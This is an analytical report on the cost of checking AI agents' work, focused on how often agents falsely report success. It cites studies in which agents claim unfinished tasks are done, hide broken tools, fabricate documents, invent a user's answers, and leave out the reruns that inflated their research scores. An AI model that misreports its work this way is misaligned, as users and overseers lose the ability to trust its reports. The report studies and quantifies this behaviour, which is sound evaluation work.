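Repairing work that scored 65% may take more than 35% of the time needed to do the task, because the models may have met the easier requirements, as Hong and colleagues point out. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit (the amount of text a model can produce) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models. Someone has to notice that mistake, repeat at least the failed runs and rewrite the conclusions based on them. A designer can see at a glance that a chart Fable 5.1 drew is too cluttered to read, but fixing it may mean drawing a new one.

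These results look much worse than GPT-5.5's 85% on GDPval, but GDPval's graders only have to say which deliverable is better, while Epoch applied its own house standards to work that often calls for judgement. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. The 65% average therefore excludes a task that was already worth delegating.

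Only GDPval and METR's first trial report a separate time for checking or repair. The other studies include that time in a larger total or show only that someone had to check or repair the work.

| Study | What the researchers recorded | Evidence on checking and repair |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Graders' review time | Direct, but for graders: 109 minutes |
| METR's 2025 trial | Screen recordings, fixing time after review | Direct: 9% of working time; 14.9 and 9.7 minutes of fixing |
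| METR's follow-up | Time for the whole task | Implied: checking is part of the total |
| METR's fixed research task | Active human time and the script's speed | Implied: checking is part of the total |
| Consultants with GPT-4 | Time for the whole task, correct answers | Implied: the extra wrong answers need repair |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Success rates and interventions | Implied: a count of interventions, not minutes |
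| Hong and colleagues | Share of requirements met | Implied: every deliverable needs revision |

### What it costs to measure an agent

Getting better figures for your own tasks costs money, usually mostly for people's time. Having an expert review each of GDPval's 220 public tasks once takes about 400 hours and costs about $19,000, and each new model produces new deliverables to review.

Trials that time people at work cost more. By the developers' forecasts, the 246 issues in METR's trial would take about 455 hours, which comes to $68,000 at $150 an hour. Lijo calculates that a trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 issues. At the same average time per issue and hourly rate, those would take 2,500 hours and cost $375,000. A team of five works about 800 hours a month, so it can't tell from a month of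 timesheets whether agents are saving 10% of its time.

Running the agent can be expensive too. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that when Artificial Analysis ran Claude Fable 5.2 on its Intelligence Index, a set of nine benchmarks, each task cost an average of $26.54 and took 45 minutes. The model generated 275 million tokens, which cost $11,000 at the list price for output. If a GDPval task cost $26.54 to run, the break-even rate in money would rise from 24% to 31%, and five runs would cost more than one expert review.

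At the other extreme, Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers used 540 sessions and cost $9.27 at list prices, less than two cents a session. The sessions were short, and a program could grade every brief against the companies' filings, so no expert had to read the briefs. When work has exact answers like these, measuring an agent's error rate costs almost nothing once somebody has built the test.

Agents don't produce the same result every time, so repeated runs are necessary, but they are easy to misread. Lijo gives the example of an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task. If a tester runs each task ten times and calls it "reliable" when at least nine attempts succeed, 38% of the tasks will pass by luck. Those tasks will average 93% success on the attempts used to select them, even though the agent is no better at them than at the rest. To get an unbiased success rate, the tester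 has to use some runs to choose the tasks and others to measure the rate, which leaves fewer runs for each purpose.

METR met the same problem in July 2026, when it had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agents started from a record of about 86 seconds and tried to beat it. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the best time will seem to make progress even if none of the changes helped. With 100 useless changes and normally distributed noise, the best time will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations faster than the true average.

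METR therefore ran the final versions again. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had made real improvements, but smaller ones than their best recorded times suggested. METR judged that only about 70% of even the best models' contributions met the contest maintainer's standard for merging a change.

To compare the agents with people, METR proposed the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent gives better value only below that budget. From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. After more than $10,000 was spent, the agents had horizons between zero and $3,000, and at $3,000 the improvement is only about 1.2%. The estimate of human cost is very uncertain, but spending more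 on the same agent helped less and less, probably because it had already found most of the improvements it could.

Hardware for experiments, four machines with H100 chips per agent, made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup was wasteful and that a better one would cost much less. Even so, a budget that covers only the model's tokens could be too low by a factor of three or more.

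Testing a change to NanoGPT is fairly cheap, because one training run takes less than two minutes and a tester can average many of them. An agent might need only an afternoon to propose a change to how a leading company trains its largest models, but METR notes that the effect may not be clear until the company has spent millions of dollars on computing.

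## How often agents report success they have not achieved

The trials above mostly measured whether an agent's work was good enough. How far a person can rely on an agent's reports also depends on what it reports when the work falls short. The brief's overclaim rate of 50% was only a round number. Published rates range from 3% to nearly 100%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the tasks researchers chose and the denominators they used.

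### Measuring the rate

To measure o, you need tasks whose outcome you can establish without relying on the agent's report. For the brief, that means comparing each figure with the filings. You then read the agent's final message for each failed task. A message that presents the work as done is a false success, one that admits a problem is an honest failure, and one that does both or neither is ambiguous. Dividing the number of false successes by the number of all failures gives o.

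*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often customer service agents report success they have not achieved. It used 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. At the end of each run, a program compares the state of the system with the state the task required. If the agent has promised a refund but the database contains none, the run counts as a failure.

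Advani sorted the 1,730 failures by searching the closing messages for two lists of phrases. "Has been processed" or "you're all set" counted as a claim of success, and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an admission of failure. This gave 616 false successes (36%), 753 honest failures (44%) and 361 ambiguous messages (21%).

Human readers agreed with 91.5% of the labels assigned by phrase matching in a sample of 200. GPT-5, given the same definitions, agreed with the human readers on only 83.5%. The sample left out the ambiguous messages. If none of those were overclaims, o is 36%, and if all of them were, it is 56%, so it's safest to report both figures.

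Someone testing their own agent will also have few failures to sort. If an analyst has 100 briefs and 20 failures, 10 of them reported as done, the 95% interval for the share of failures reported as done (o) is about 30% to 70%. With the success rate (w) at 80%, the share of "done" reports that are false (d) could be from 7% to 15%.

Recorded failures can also be wrong. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined a public leaderboard on which a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on some airline tasks. The general-purpose agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader, so the leaderboard had scored only about half of its runs and stored the rest as failures. Once Liu graded the ungraded runs, the overall gap closed.

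Mistakes like this inflate o, because a truthful report of success on an ungraded run looks like a false one. Suppose 20 of the analyst's 80 good briefs went ungraded and were counted as failures. Then 40 briefs would appear as failures, 30 of them reported as done, so o would rise from 50% to 75% and d from 11% to 33%. Advani dropped runs that had no score, but that doesn't remove ungraded runs already stored as zeros by a leaderboard. Liu's audit also covered the tau2-bench leaderboard, where Advani's runs came from. Liu recommends that leaderboards publish the share of runs they graded.

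### Why the setting matters

Advani found that agents falsely reported success in 45% to 48% of their failures in the airline and retail settings, but in only 3% in telecom. The paper's counts can also be used to calculate w and d, assuming agents report all their real successes. In the table, the lower figure in each range counts only clear false successes, and the higher figure also counts every ambiguous message.

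| Setting | Runs | Acceptance rate (w) | Overclaim rate (o) | Defect rate among success claims (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 78% | 45% to 62% | 11% to 15% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 78% | 47% to 71% | 12% to 17% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 89% | 3% to 21% | 0.4% to 2.6% |
| All | 9,876 | 82% | 36% to 56% | 7% to 11% |

In the airline and retail settings, only the agent can change the database, and the customer has to rely on the agent's account of what happened. In the telecom setting, the simulated customer can check independently. If the agent says the phone works when it doesn't, the customer can object and the conversation continues.

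Advani's sorting uses only the closing message, so a false claim that the customer challenged halfway through would not count. The 3% may therefore be low because customers caught the false claims, rather than because agents made fewer of them. Advani treats the result as a hypothesis, since it rests on 15 cases in a single setting that may differ from the others in further ways. Still, it suggests that the overclaim rate for one kind of work is a poor guide to the rate for another. For example, a wrong margin in a brief can go unnoticed for months, whereas people soon find out that a meeting room was not booked.

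Overclaim rates differed about as much between models as between settings. GPT-5.2 reported success on 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking on 79%, with two Claude models at 30% to 35%. Qwen's model reasons at length before it answers, but when it falsely reported success, it tended to reason that the action should have worked without checking whether it had. If two agents each succeed on 80% of tasks, overclaim rates of 13% and 79% give d values of 3% and 16%. All these models are now several releases old, so the figures are more useful for showing how widely agents can differ than for choosing one.

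### Which total to divide by

Advani's second dataset shows how much a rate can change with the choice of denominator. AppWorld is a benchmark of tasks in apps for email, payments, shopping and music. The agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" every time they finished, which made their reports uninformative. The other two designs falsely reported success in 1,425 of 3,510 runs.

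| Divided by | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on which the agent reported an outcome | 1,879 | 76% |
| All failures | 2,921 | 49% |
| All runs | 3,510 | 41% |
| All reports of success | 2,014 | 71% |

The published rate of false success is 76%, but it leaves out 1,042 failed runs in which the agent stopped partway and reported nothing. When those are included, agents reported success in 49% of failed runs. Of the runs they reported as successes, 71% had failed. That share is so high mainly because these older models, such as GPT-4o, succeeded on only 17% of the runs. Publishing the number of runs, successes and false successes lets readers work out whichever rate they need.

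Smyth and colleagues provide figures for newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their 12 agents did 1,140 file reviews and left at least one file completely unread in 774 of them. In those incomplete reviews, the agents explicitly claimed to have covered everything in 409, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. They therefore made explicit false claims in 36% of all reviews and 53% of the incomplete ones. If silence also counts as a claim of completeness, these figures rise to 55% and 80%.

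If the agents also claimed completeness whenever they had opened every file, 53% of their claims of completeness were false. The share of reviews that were incomplete is also 53%, but this is a coincidence. These rates measure only whether the agent opened the files, not how good the review was.

Which agent looks better can depend on whether failing to mention a gap counts as a false report. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed full coverage in 10% of its incomplete reviews, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5. But Grok did not mention the gap in another 66%, while Opus admitted it in all the rest of its incomplete reviews. A reader who assumes that a review is complete unless told otherwise would be misled by 76% of Grok's incomplete reviews and 59% of Opus's.

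Smyth and colleagues deliberately used large, nested sets of files, partly because agents didn't reliably overclaim on simpler ones, so their rates probably don't apply to a review of three short documents. In a separate experiment with six models, telling agents to share the work among subagents (copies that each take a part) made them more likely to open every file, but no more honest in their reports. When they still missed some files, they failed to disclose it in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

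### When a tool is broken

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. In some, the tool for reading files was broken or the file didn't contain the answer. In others, the agent had to download a document without a download tool, and sometimes the document didn't exist. In another type of task, the file was unreadable and there was a readable decoy with a similar name next to it.

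GPT-5 judged each case from the instructions, the document and the agent's final response. It looked for specific admissions, such as that the file would not open or that the answer came from another source. An agent that guessed and said so counted as honest.

When the reading tool was broken, Kimi-k2 concealed the failure in 97.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, at 27.5%. In 90% of cases, GLM-4.5 answered from a decoy without disclosing it. Several models that could not download a document wrote one and presented it as the real document.

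Because every task was a failure, these rates have the same denominator as o, but they apply only to failures caused by broken tools. To convert them into a share of all tasks, you need to know how often your tools break. If they break on 2% of tasks and the agent conceals it half the time, 1% of all tasks will end in a false report for this reason.

Guo and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier. *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, a year later, found mostly lower rates, but the tests differ too much to show a trend. Guo and colleagues got only limited improvements from changing the prompt, while adding one sentence made a large difference in the later study. That sentence may have worked by giving the agent an acceptable way to report that it had no answer, since Guo and colleagues found that strict output formats made concealment more common.

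### Real coding sessions

Benchmarks can't show how often overclaims occur in ordinary use. In 2026, researchers looked for overclaims in 8,600 real coding sessions, some from their own work and some from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers. They found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions.

Claude Opus 5 judged the transcripts using a written rubric. It flagged a session if the agent had accurate information available but its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete, or better tested, than the transcript supported. A flagged session was severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued as strongly as it could against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it.

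In one severe case, the agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up a decision for each question and saved the list to the project as the user's choices. In another case, the agent listed a menu link as "verified working" although it could not see the page. The judge counted this as overselling, but not as severe.

The 1.8% is not directly comparable to Advani's 45%, because it is a share of all sessions, including those where everything went well, and counts only the worst cases. In the brief's example, 10% of all tasks end in an overclaim. If 18% of those were severe, the severe rate would also be 1.8% of all tasks. Sessions are also longer than tasks. *SWE-chat* describes 6,000 sessions with more than 63,000 user prompts, an average of over ten per session.

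Nobody recorded which tasks in these sessions failed, so o can't be calculated. The rubric also covers some claims that may have been true, such as a statement that tests passed when the agent hadn't run them. It may also miss agents that misled by leaving something out, which the researchers found difficult to catch because the judge had to check the whole transcript for what was missing.

Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 23% of all misalignments between developers and agents. The analysis identified misalignments by looking for places where a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, so the 23% is a share of the problems people noticed and excludes every false report that someone believed.

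AI companies have begun to track overclaiming in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and warns in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on its subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. Smyth and colleagues quote no rates from these cards. Even with an exact rate for coding traffic, a user would need the number of failed tasks to calculate o.

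False reports of success may be less common in ordinary coding, since users can run the code and see what happens. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, a researcher who often gives agents long, difficult tasks that are hard to check expects to see more overselling than most users do. Difficulty alone doesn't explain overselling, though, because on AppWorld the share of false successes among reported failures fell from 88% on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest.

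### Research reports

Research is difficult and hard to check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two agents had to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5's didn't improve performance.

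Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents had repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the same kind of luck that METR removed from its NanoGPT results. Transcripts show that both agents recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its reruns at all. Both write-ups also described the agents' methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

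Owen and Bye note that the claims about novelty weren't directly untrue, so a search for false statements could miss them. They are still overclaims in the sense used here, because they present the task as done well when it wasn't. Two write-ups are too few to estimate a rate, but they show why Owen and Bye think a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers, which Kirgis and colleagues call a *shadow evaluation*. They rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

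The agents' problem was mainly failure, not overclaiming. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. When they first declared the papers finished, they reported that their own AI reviewer had rated the papers "Weak Reject", and listed what they would do with more time. Anyone who read those reports would have known that the papers weren't ready without having to check the work.

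Some conclusions in the papers went too far. One agent tested a few possible warning signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The human reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both agents also cited a favourable verdict from the most lenient of their outside AI reviewers. A report can be honest about whether the whole task succeeded and still overstate individual findings, so it helps to judge the two separately.

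The difference may be because the agents in the shadow evaluations kept getting a clear signal of failure, as their own reviewer never accepted a draft. Epoch's agents were working toward a score that they could raise by trying again. With so few runs and different models, this is only a guess. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls the findings of the shadow evaluations tentative, since they cover two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them.

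EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports a larger count. The researchers assessed 135 AI-generated papers and found what they called integrity defects in 114 of them, or 84%. That is a share of all papers, and an integrity defect need not be a false claim of success, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents report success they have not achieved.

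### Whether the agent's confidence helps

An agent that overclaims might still give useful warning if it reported how confident it was. Two properties matter here. An agent is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. It has good *discrimination* if it is more confident about the tasks it gets right than about the ones it gets wrong.

Suppose 80 of the analyst's 100 briefs are good. An agent that reports 80% confidence in every brief is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the analyst decide which briefs to check. Another agent reports 95% confidence in 80 of the briefs and 20% in the other 20, and is right about that often in each group. It is just as well calibrated, but 16 of the 20 bad briefs are in the low-confidence group, so the analyst can check that group first.

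Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of tests of how reliable AI agents are, reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent leading models. Discrimination has not improved consistently, and on some benchmarks it has got worse. So for now, an agent's average confidence may be a reasonable estimate of w, which helps in deciding whether to delegate, but its confidence in a particular brief is much weaker evidence that the brief is sound. Confident wording is no better a guide, and it misleads even AI reviewers.

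These are general trends, and a particular agent may do better on a particular kind of task. A user can test this by asking the agent for a confidence figure with every deliverable, then fully checking a random sample from the more confident half and another from the less confident half. If the defect rates are about the same, the figures don't help in choosing what to check.

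## How overclaiming raises the cost of checking

When an agent overclaims, the person has to do a full review to find out that the work is no good, and then do the task by hand anyway. If the agent had admitted that it failed, the person could have skipped the review. The break-even rule (M + V)/H counts a review for every attempt, so it fits only an agent that always reports success.

### The break-even rate for a partly honest agent

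Every attempt costs M. A share w of attempts succeed, and the agent falsely reports success on a further (1 − w)o, so the person reviews w + (1 − w)o of them. They also do the 1 − w failed tasks by hand, whatever the agent reported. The expected time per task is

M + [w + (1 − w)o]V + (1 − w)H.

Delegating saves time when this is less than H. Collecting the terms in w gives the break-even acceptance rate

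w* = (M + oV) / (H − (1 − o)V).

If the agent overclaims every failure, o is 1 and this reduces to the earlier rule. If it never overclaims, w* is M/(H − V), which is tiny for an agent that runs quickly. GDPval's times (H = 404, V = 109, M = 4.5) give these results:

| Overclaim rate (o) | Break-even rate (w*) | Time per task, GPT-5 (w = 39%) | Time per task, GPT-5.5 (w = 84.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
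| 0 | 1.5% | 293 min | 158 min |
| 50% | 17% | 327 min | 166 min |
| 100% | 28% | 360 min | 175 min |

Patwardhan and colleagues don't separate admitted failures from overclaimed ones. The formula and the table are this report's own calculations, using their times and OpenAI's win rates.

Honest reporting matters most for weak agents, which have more failures to report. A GPT-5 user can lose 66 minutes per task to overclaiming, but a GPT-5.5 user only 16. GPT-4o, which had a 12.5% win rate, slowed experts down under the earlier rule, but it would have saved them time if it had reported at least two thirds of its failures.

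Like the earlier rule, the formula assumes that reviewers catch every defect and that every failure means starting again. It also assumes that the agent never reports good work as a failure, and it uses the same V for true and false claims, although some false claims take seconds to catch. For example, Patwardhan and colleagues found that Gemini and Grok often promised a deliverable but didn't provide it.

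M isn't constant either. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop computer tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, some of them impossible. Its failed runs cost 3.7 times as much as its successful ones. A first stage checked whether each task was possible, and a correct refusal there cost less than a cent. The seven impossible tasks that passed this check cost 37 cents each, and all ended in a false claim of success. An agent that admits failure early therefore saves running costs as well as a review, and the saving in running costs matters more when a run costs dollars.

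### What a claim of success is worth

The formula for d, the defect rate among success claims, is an application of Bayes' rule. It divides the probability of a false claim of success by the probability of any claim of success:

d = (1 − w)o / (w + (1 − w)o).

For an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks:

| Overclaim rate (o) | Success claims per 100 tasks | False claims | d | Review time per false claim found |
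|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 30 | 30% | 6 hours |
| 50% | 85 | 15 | 17.6% | 10 hours |
| 10% | 73 | 3 | 4.1% | 44 hours |

The last column uses GDPval's review time. With an honest agent, a reviewer can review for a week without finding a defect, so whether to keep reviewing everything depends on how much harm a missed defect would do.

In the top row, the report is worthless because the reader expects 30% of the work to be bad both before and after reading it. The agent Kumar and colleagues tested came close to this. It failed 19.7% of its tasks, and 19.3% of its success claims were false. It claimed success on 64 of its 71 failures. It didn't admit the other seven either, since it ran out of steps on six and a content filter stopped one.

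An average d can hide large differences between tasks. This agent's success claims were right 88% of the time when it made them within ten steps, but only 41% of the time when it made them after more than fifty.

Overclaims also make true reports less useful. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, agents that opened every file missed 32% of the planted defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. If the first group also said their reviews were complete, a reader who couldn't tell the two groups apart would rely on reviews that missed 46% of the defects on average.

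### Whether false reports take longer to check

A persuasive false report could take longer to check than a true one because much of the evidence in it is real. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded the code to the wrong copy of the project. The user found out only because the original request to merge the code still showed conflicts.

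Sometimes the evidence that a task is finished is false. In a test from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged confirmation, and declared the task finished without looking at the order's status. A reviewer who relied on the same confirmation would make the same mistake, so a proper check has to include the order's status.

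If false claims took twice as long to check as true ones, and the agent claimed success on half its failures, the break-even rate using GDPval's times would rise from 17% to 28%. It would also be 28% if the agent claimed success on every failure and all checks took the normal time. But false claims might be quicker to check, because a reviewer can stop at the first fatal fault but has to review good work in full.

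No study seems to have timed reviewers on true and false reports of comparable work. The closest evidence comes from Gong, Pinna and colleagues' *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026). They examined 23,247 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by agents, and used a scoring rule to flag the 1.7% whose descriptions matched the code poorly. In a sample they labelled by hand, the most common mismatch was a description of changes the agent hadn't made. Projects accepted 28% of the flagged requests, compared with 80% of the rest. They took an average of 56 hours to merge the flagged requests they accepted, compared with 16 hours for the others.

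Gong and colleagues describe the difference as about 40 hours of wasted effort per request, but those hours include all the time when nobody was looking at the code. The flagged requests received fewer reviews and comments than the others. Only 115 of them were merged. Flagged requests from OpenAI's Codex took much longer to merge than its other requests, while the eight from GitHub Copilot were merged sooner. The overall delay remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. This suggests that misleading descriptions slow projects down, but it doesn't show that anyone spent longer checking.

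People may instead check less when a report sounds confident. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that only 26% of participants who worked with an overconfident AI noticed the overconfidence. The rate of misuse, or over-reliance on the AI, was 41% in this group, compared with 28% for people whose AI reported its confidence accurately. Advani found a similar weakness in AI reviewers, which scored runs with confident closing messages as much more complete, whether or not the agent had succeeded. A persuasive overclaim may therefore leave V unchanged or reduce it, while letting more defects through at the higher cost c.

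### After someone discovers an overclaim

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* traced 286 cases in which a user challenged a false or unsupported claim. Resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The median was 5.6 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32. These times exclude the user's reading and thinking. They also include repairs that would have been necessary even if the agent had admitted the fault, so it's unclear how much of the time was due to the false report.

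Discovering an overclaim can also make people trust the agent's other reports less. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people judge whether a simulated AI's answers were correct, given its stated confidence in each, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgments. After five confident errors, people bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 in a group that saw no such errors, and they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confident errors on maths questions also reduced bets on trivia questions, and errors on trivia reduced bets on maths. A single error had no statistically significant effect.

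Other studies have similar findings. An exploratory analysis in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that people who did worse because they relied on an AI then trusted it less and performed worse on later tasks. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 11 of 15 researchers had to keep verifying the output to re-establish their trust. None of these studies measured how much checking time an overclaim adds.

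Someone who already reviews everything has no checks to add after losing trust in an agent. An analyst who goes from checking one brief in five to checking them all spends another 22 minutes per brief on average. That time is wasted only if the analyst's earlier trust was justified, so the extra checking is worthwhile at the original defect rate of 11% but not at 2%.

Some loss of trust is usually justified. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 sampled reports, and more than one in 100 of them. Someone who finds one such claim should therefore expect another in the same report. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that problems between developers and agents tended to persist across sessions in the same project. In the betting game, by contrast, the simulated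 AI went back to reporting its confidence accurately, so people's continued caution cost them money.

### Agents that report failure too readily

An agent can also be wrong when it admits failure. Let f be the share of good deliverables that the agent reports as failures. If the person redoes these tasks without looking at the agent's work, each false alarm saves a review but wastes a finished task. On GDPval's figures, that costs H − V, or 295 minutes, while an overclaim costs 109. One false alarm wastes as much time as 2.7 overclaims. The break-even rate becomes

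w* = (M + oV) / ((1 − f)(H − V) + oV).

Suppose a change to the prompt stops an agent from overclaiming but makes it reject a fraction f of its good work. For GPT-5.5, which has few failures to report, the change would save time only if f stayed below 6.6%. For GPT-5, f could be as high as 58%. These limits assume that someone would otherwise have caught every overclaim. If nobody checks, each overclaim costs c, and the change may be worthwhile even at a much higher f.

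For the robot-control agents in CodeActionBench, f was at most 2% to 12%. For an agent with GPT-5.5's success rate, an f in that range would waste 5 to 30 minutes per task.

Warnings from outside the agent can cause the same problem. Kumar and colleagues built a monitor that checks for signs of trouble during a run, such as repeated actions. In a simulation that stopped each run at the first alarm, with the threshold set to stop 10% of successful runs, the model generated 28% less text, but the share of tasks solved fell from 80% to 72%. With GDPval's times, the lost work would add 24 minutes per task, more than the 19 minutes that catching every overclaim would save.

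Reviewing the tasks an agent reports as failed can recover some good work. This saves time if the share that is actually good exceeds V/H, which is 27% on GDPval's figures. If GPT-5.5 reported half its failures as successes and 10% of its good work as failures, 53% of its reported failures would be good, so it would be worth reviewing them all. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the weaker agent that Kumar and colleagues tested, reported failure 142 times. Their counts imply that it had solved between 12 and 17 of those tasks, or about one in ten, which is too few to justify reviewing them.

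Stating too little confidence also affects trust. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that five correct answers with low stated confidence reduced people's later earnings from 5.2 to 4.2 cents per question, nearly as much as five confident errors, which reduced them to 4.0 cents.

An agent that claims success less often isn't necessarily more believable when it does. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* tested six agents that worked from a text version of the page. Four of them claimed completion in nearly every run, and 54% to 85% of those claims were false. The other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, claimed completion in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of their claims were false. Their users would have about a third fewer claims to check, but those claims would be no more reliable than the ones from the best of the other four agents.

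### When a more accurate agent is less believable

Suppose one agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 10% of its failures as successes, while another succeeds on 90% but reports every failure as a success. The second agent is more accurate, but 10% of its success claims are false, compared with 4.1% for the first. It would have to succeed on 96% of tasks for its success claims to be as reliable as the first agent's.

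Someone who reviews everything is still better off with the second agent, which takes 154 minutes per task on GDPval's times, compared with 205 for the first. For someone who accepts every success claim unchecked, the choice depends on c, the time lost to each escaped defect. Over 100 tasks, the first agent lets three defects through and leaves 27 admitted failures, which take about 182 hours to redo. The second lets ten defects through and leaves nothing to redo, so the first is better if each escaped defect loses them more than about 26 hours.

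The agents that Kumar and colleagues compared show part of this pattern. The stronger one solved 80% of its tasks and claimed success on 90% of the tasks it failed. UI-TARS solved 31% and claimed success on 48% of its failures. The stronger agent's success claims were still more reliable, with 19% false compared with 55% for UI-TARS. If it had overclaimed at UI-TARS's rate, 11% of its success claims would have been false.

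Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater capability removed the agent's willingness to report trouble, but comparing two agents that differ in both model and software can't establish that. The stronger agent was also instructed to declare failure only after unrecoverable errors, and not to question the first stage's verdict that a task was possible. On four of the seven impossible tasks that the first stage let through, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the task couldn't be done, then deferred to that verdict. Different instructions might have lowered o with the same model.

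There is better evidence that using a more capable model doesn't fix the problem by itself. Smyth and colleagues compared models within the Claude and GPT families and found that stronger models that had left files unread were about as likely to give a misleading report as weaker models that had done the same. Tang and colleagues found that problems between developers and coding agents became less frequent overall between 2024 and 2026, while false self-reports made up a growing share of them. This suggests that agents' work improved faster than their reports, although it doesn't mean false reports became more frequent. Someone who switches to a better model therefore needs to measure both o and w again.

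## Deciding how hard to check one deliverable

The rules so far treat the checking time V as fixed, so a person either does a full check or skips it. In practice, people also choose how long to check. The analyst could compare two of the brief's nine figures with the filings, compare all nine, or compare all nine and then look for missing notes. Each extra minute raises the chance of finding a defect, but usually by less than the minute before.

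### Checking as a search

Lijo treats checking as a search and uses a formula that B. O. Koopman worked out for the US Navy in 1946. If a deliverable has a defect, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/κ),

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. The formula assumes that a defect nobody has found yet is equally likely to turn up in any minute, however long the search has already lasted. With κ = 5, a checker finds 63% of defects in five minutes, 86% in ten and 98% in twenty.

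The best checking time comes from comparing the cost of one more minute with what it saves. After V minutes, the chance that the deliverable has a defect and the checker has missed it is d × exp(−V/κ), where d is the defect rate among success claims. The checker finds such a defect at a rate of 1/κ per minute, and finding it saves the escape cost c minus the repair cost R. Another minute is therefore worthwhile as long as

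d × exp(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ > 1.

The checker should stop when the two sides are equal, which gives

V = κ ln(d/d†), where d† = κ/(c − R).

The threshold d† is the defect rate below which even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves. In Lijo's example, κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so d† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The expected cost in the table covers checking, repairs and escaped defects.

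| Defect rate (d) | Best checking time | Escaped defects | Expected cost with the best check | Expected cost with no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 min | 0.5% | 3 min | 3 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 5.9 min | 6 min |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 0.85% | 12 min | 18 min |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 18 min | 60 min |
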